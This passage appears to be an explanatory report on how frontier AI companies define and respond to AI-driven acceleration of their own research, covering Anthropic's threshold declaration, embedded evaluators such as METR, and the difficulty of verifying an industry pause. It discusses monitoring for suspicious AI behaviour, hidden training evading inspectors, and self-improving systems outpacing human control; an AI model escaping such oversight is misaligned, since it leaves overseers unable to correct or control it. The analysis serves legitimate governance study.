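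- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be nearly enough to achieve this.

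Anthropic clarified the threshold in July 2026. If AI doubles the pace of research, but progress would otherwise have slowed by half because ideas have become so hard to find, the overall pace stays the same and Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration. This makes sense because the company wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also means that a company could hand most of its research to AI without reaching the threshold, as long as its models could not yet replace the whole research staff.

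The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

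The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. At the lower level, AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the higher level, AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Company and level | Pace that counts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned work on security, monitoring and testing, with published risk reports |
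| OpenAI, Critical | Five times as fast, for several months | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower level | "Substantially" faster, with no number | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security for the model's weights and a reviewed safety case |

The same acceleration can therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's lower level would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's response is the strictest, but it applies only after a much larger acceleration.

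Rivals' behaviour affects all three policies. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind says the value of its measures depends on how widely others adopt them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone because careless companies could then overtake careful ones.

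*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its writer's personal views, predicted that this move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The earlier promises were therefore weaker than they looked, but breaking them would at least have required Anthropic to change the policy in public.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold

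In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the version of the threshold then in force, but said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

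Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had still not reached a doubling, but that it was less confident of this than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. METR was also unsure, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not reached that threshold.

The next statements came in documents for investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. A company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in such a filing, so changes in the wording matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions:

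- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

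The day before the third filing, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is about where Anthropic expects its research to go rather than about one model.

Counting expected progress helps because benchmarks can only show an acceleration after the faster research has produced better models, and by then a decision about safety may come too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. In its filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

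#### What the declaration requires

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under its policy, the company plans at this point to fund ambitious research on protecting its systems against the world's best-equipped attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It will test Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by examining the model's inner workings. Its own staff should become better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined.

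Anthropic also plans to publish risk reports on this work and have at least one independent party review them. The review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that outside researchers would need to assess the risk. The reviewer then receives an almost complete copy within a week of the company's board receiving the report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

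This rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's declaration was about expected models and the company's overall pace, so the rule, read literally, may not apply yet. Zinner says Anthropic is still evaluating the implications and has promised further reports.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then match them. The leading companies are often only months apart and keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic may rarely have enough evidence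 for either situation. It can still choose to pause at any time.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals create much of the same risk anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too. The trust is a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

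*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future leading models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

That statement describes Anthropic's present plans, which the company has a strong reason to reconsider. On Mowshowitz's reading, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic could pursue that plan and keep people in charge only if those people can follow what the AI is doing. The filing warns that the company may lose sight of some processes as Claude takes on more of the work, and that people may then find them hard to understand and control.

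### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the information needed to judge these risks would also help competitors or attackers, so companies do not want to publish it. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by reviewing the evidence inside the company and publishing their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

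Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. For METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that most of the best evidence was missing.

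OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed area of work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. During a fast takeoff, a warning published three months late may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

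In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

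METR's later work partly answers the charge about independence. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of how much Anthropic's work had accelerated, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR has no legal power to order changes, as a bank supervisor does, and can only publish for as long as Anthropic gives it access.

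Access alone does not make an evaluation good. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Even an evaluator who sees every document may have no reliable way to measure how much of a company's progress is due to AI.

### What a pause would have to prove

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to use that option if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

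Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic compares it to arms control, where countries have successfully checked one another's missiles under agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it needs have many other uses. Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The reward for cheating is also large, because a company that secretly continues could take the lead while the others wait.

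Better algorithms would make hidden training easier. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. A limit based on the number of chips would have to fall at the same rate to keep preventing the training of the same models.

A self-improvement loop adds another difficulty because much of the research behind it does not need a large training run. Ren and colleagues ran a search with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold, for about $45. The gains were modest, but inspectors looking only for huge training runs would miss work this cheap. Companies could agree to stop large runs but keep improving their scaffolds, kernels and training methods, then make a sudden jump when the pause ended. An agreement on the pace of AI-driven research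 would therefore need some way to monitor research inside the companies.

In a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down, Amodei proposed that each leading company take in evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic promised to take this step on its own. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that it will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

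Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to cheat in its known offices and data centres, but they would not help with a secret project elsewhere. The leading Chinese companies would also have to accept them. Anthropic notes that earlier arms control systems took decades to build because countries needed time to develop the equipment and the trust. Anthropic could pause by itself immediately, but it expects this would mainly change which company is in front.

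The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with the warning in Anthropic's June essay but argues that the company understated how hard the technology would be to control. Others doubt the company's motives. Gyges wrote that presenting METR as a real check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to avoid oversight.

Anthropic has a plausible commercial motive for arguing for a slowdown. A slowdown that holds every company in its current position suits whoever is ahead, and warnings about how powerful its products are can help a company that is about to sell shares. Keeping METR's evidence from competitors also serves both safety and Anthropic's lead. None of this makes the argument for slowing down wrong, since a company can profit from saying something true. But a promise to slow down only if everyone else does requires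 very little of the company until the others agree. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is better evidence of good faith, because it has already led to public criticism of the company.

### Laws and the US government

Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests countries coordinate their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Current laws do much less than this.

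California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also covers risks from models that a company uses internally. This matters for self-improvement because a company might use its best research model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In the European Union, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying serious risks. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Neither the law nor the code limits how fast a company may improve its models.

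The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In early November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

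Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, after which Congress may take a different view. After the election, the AI policy publication *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.
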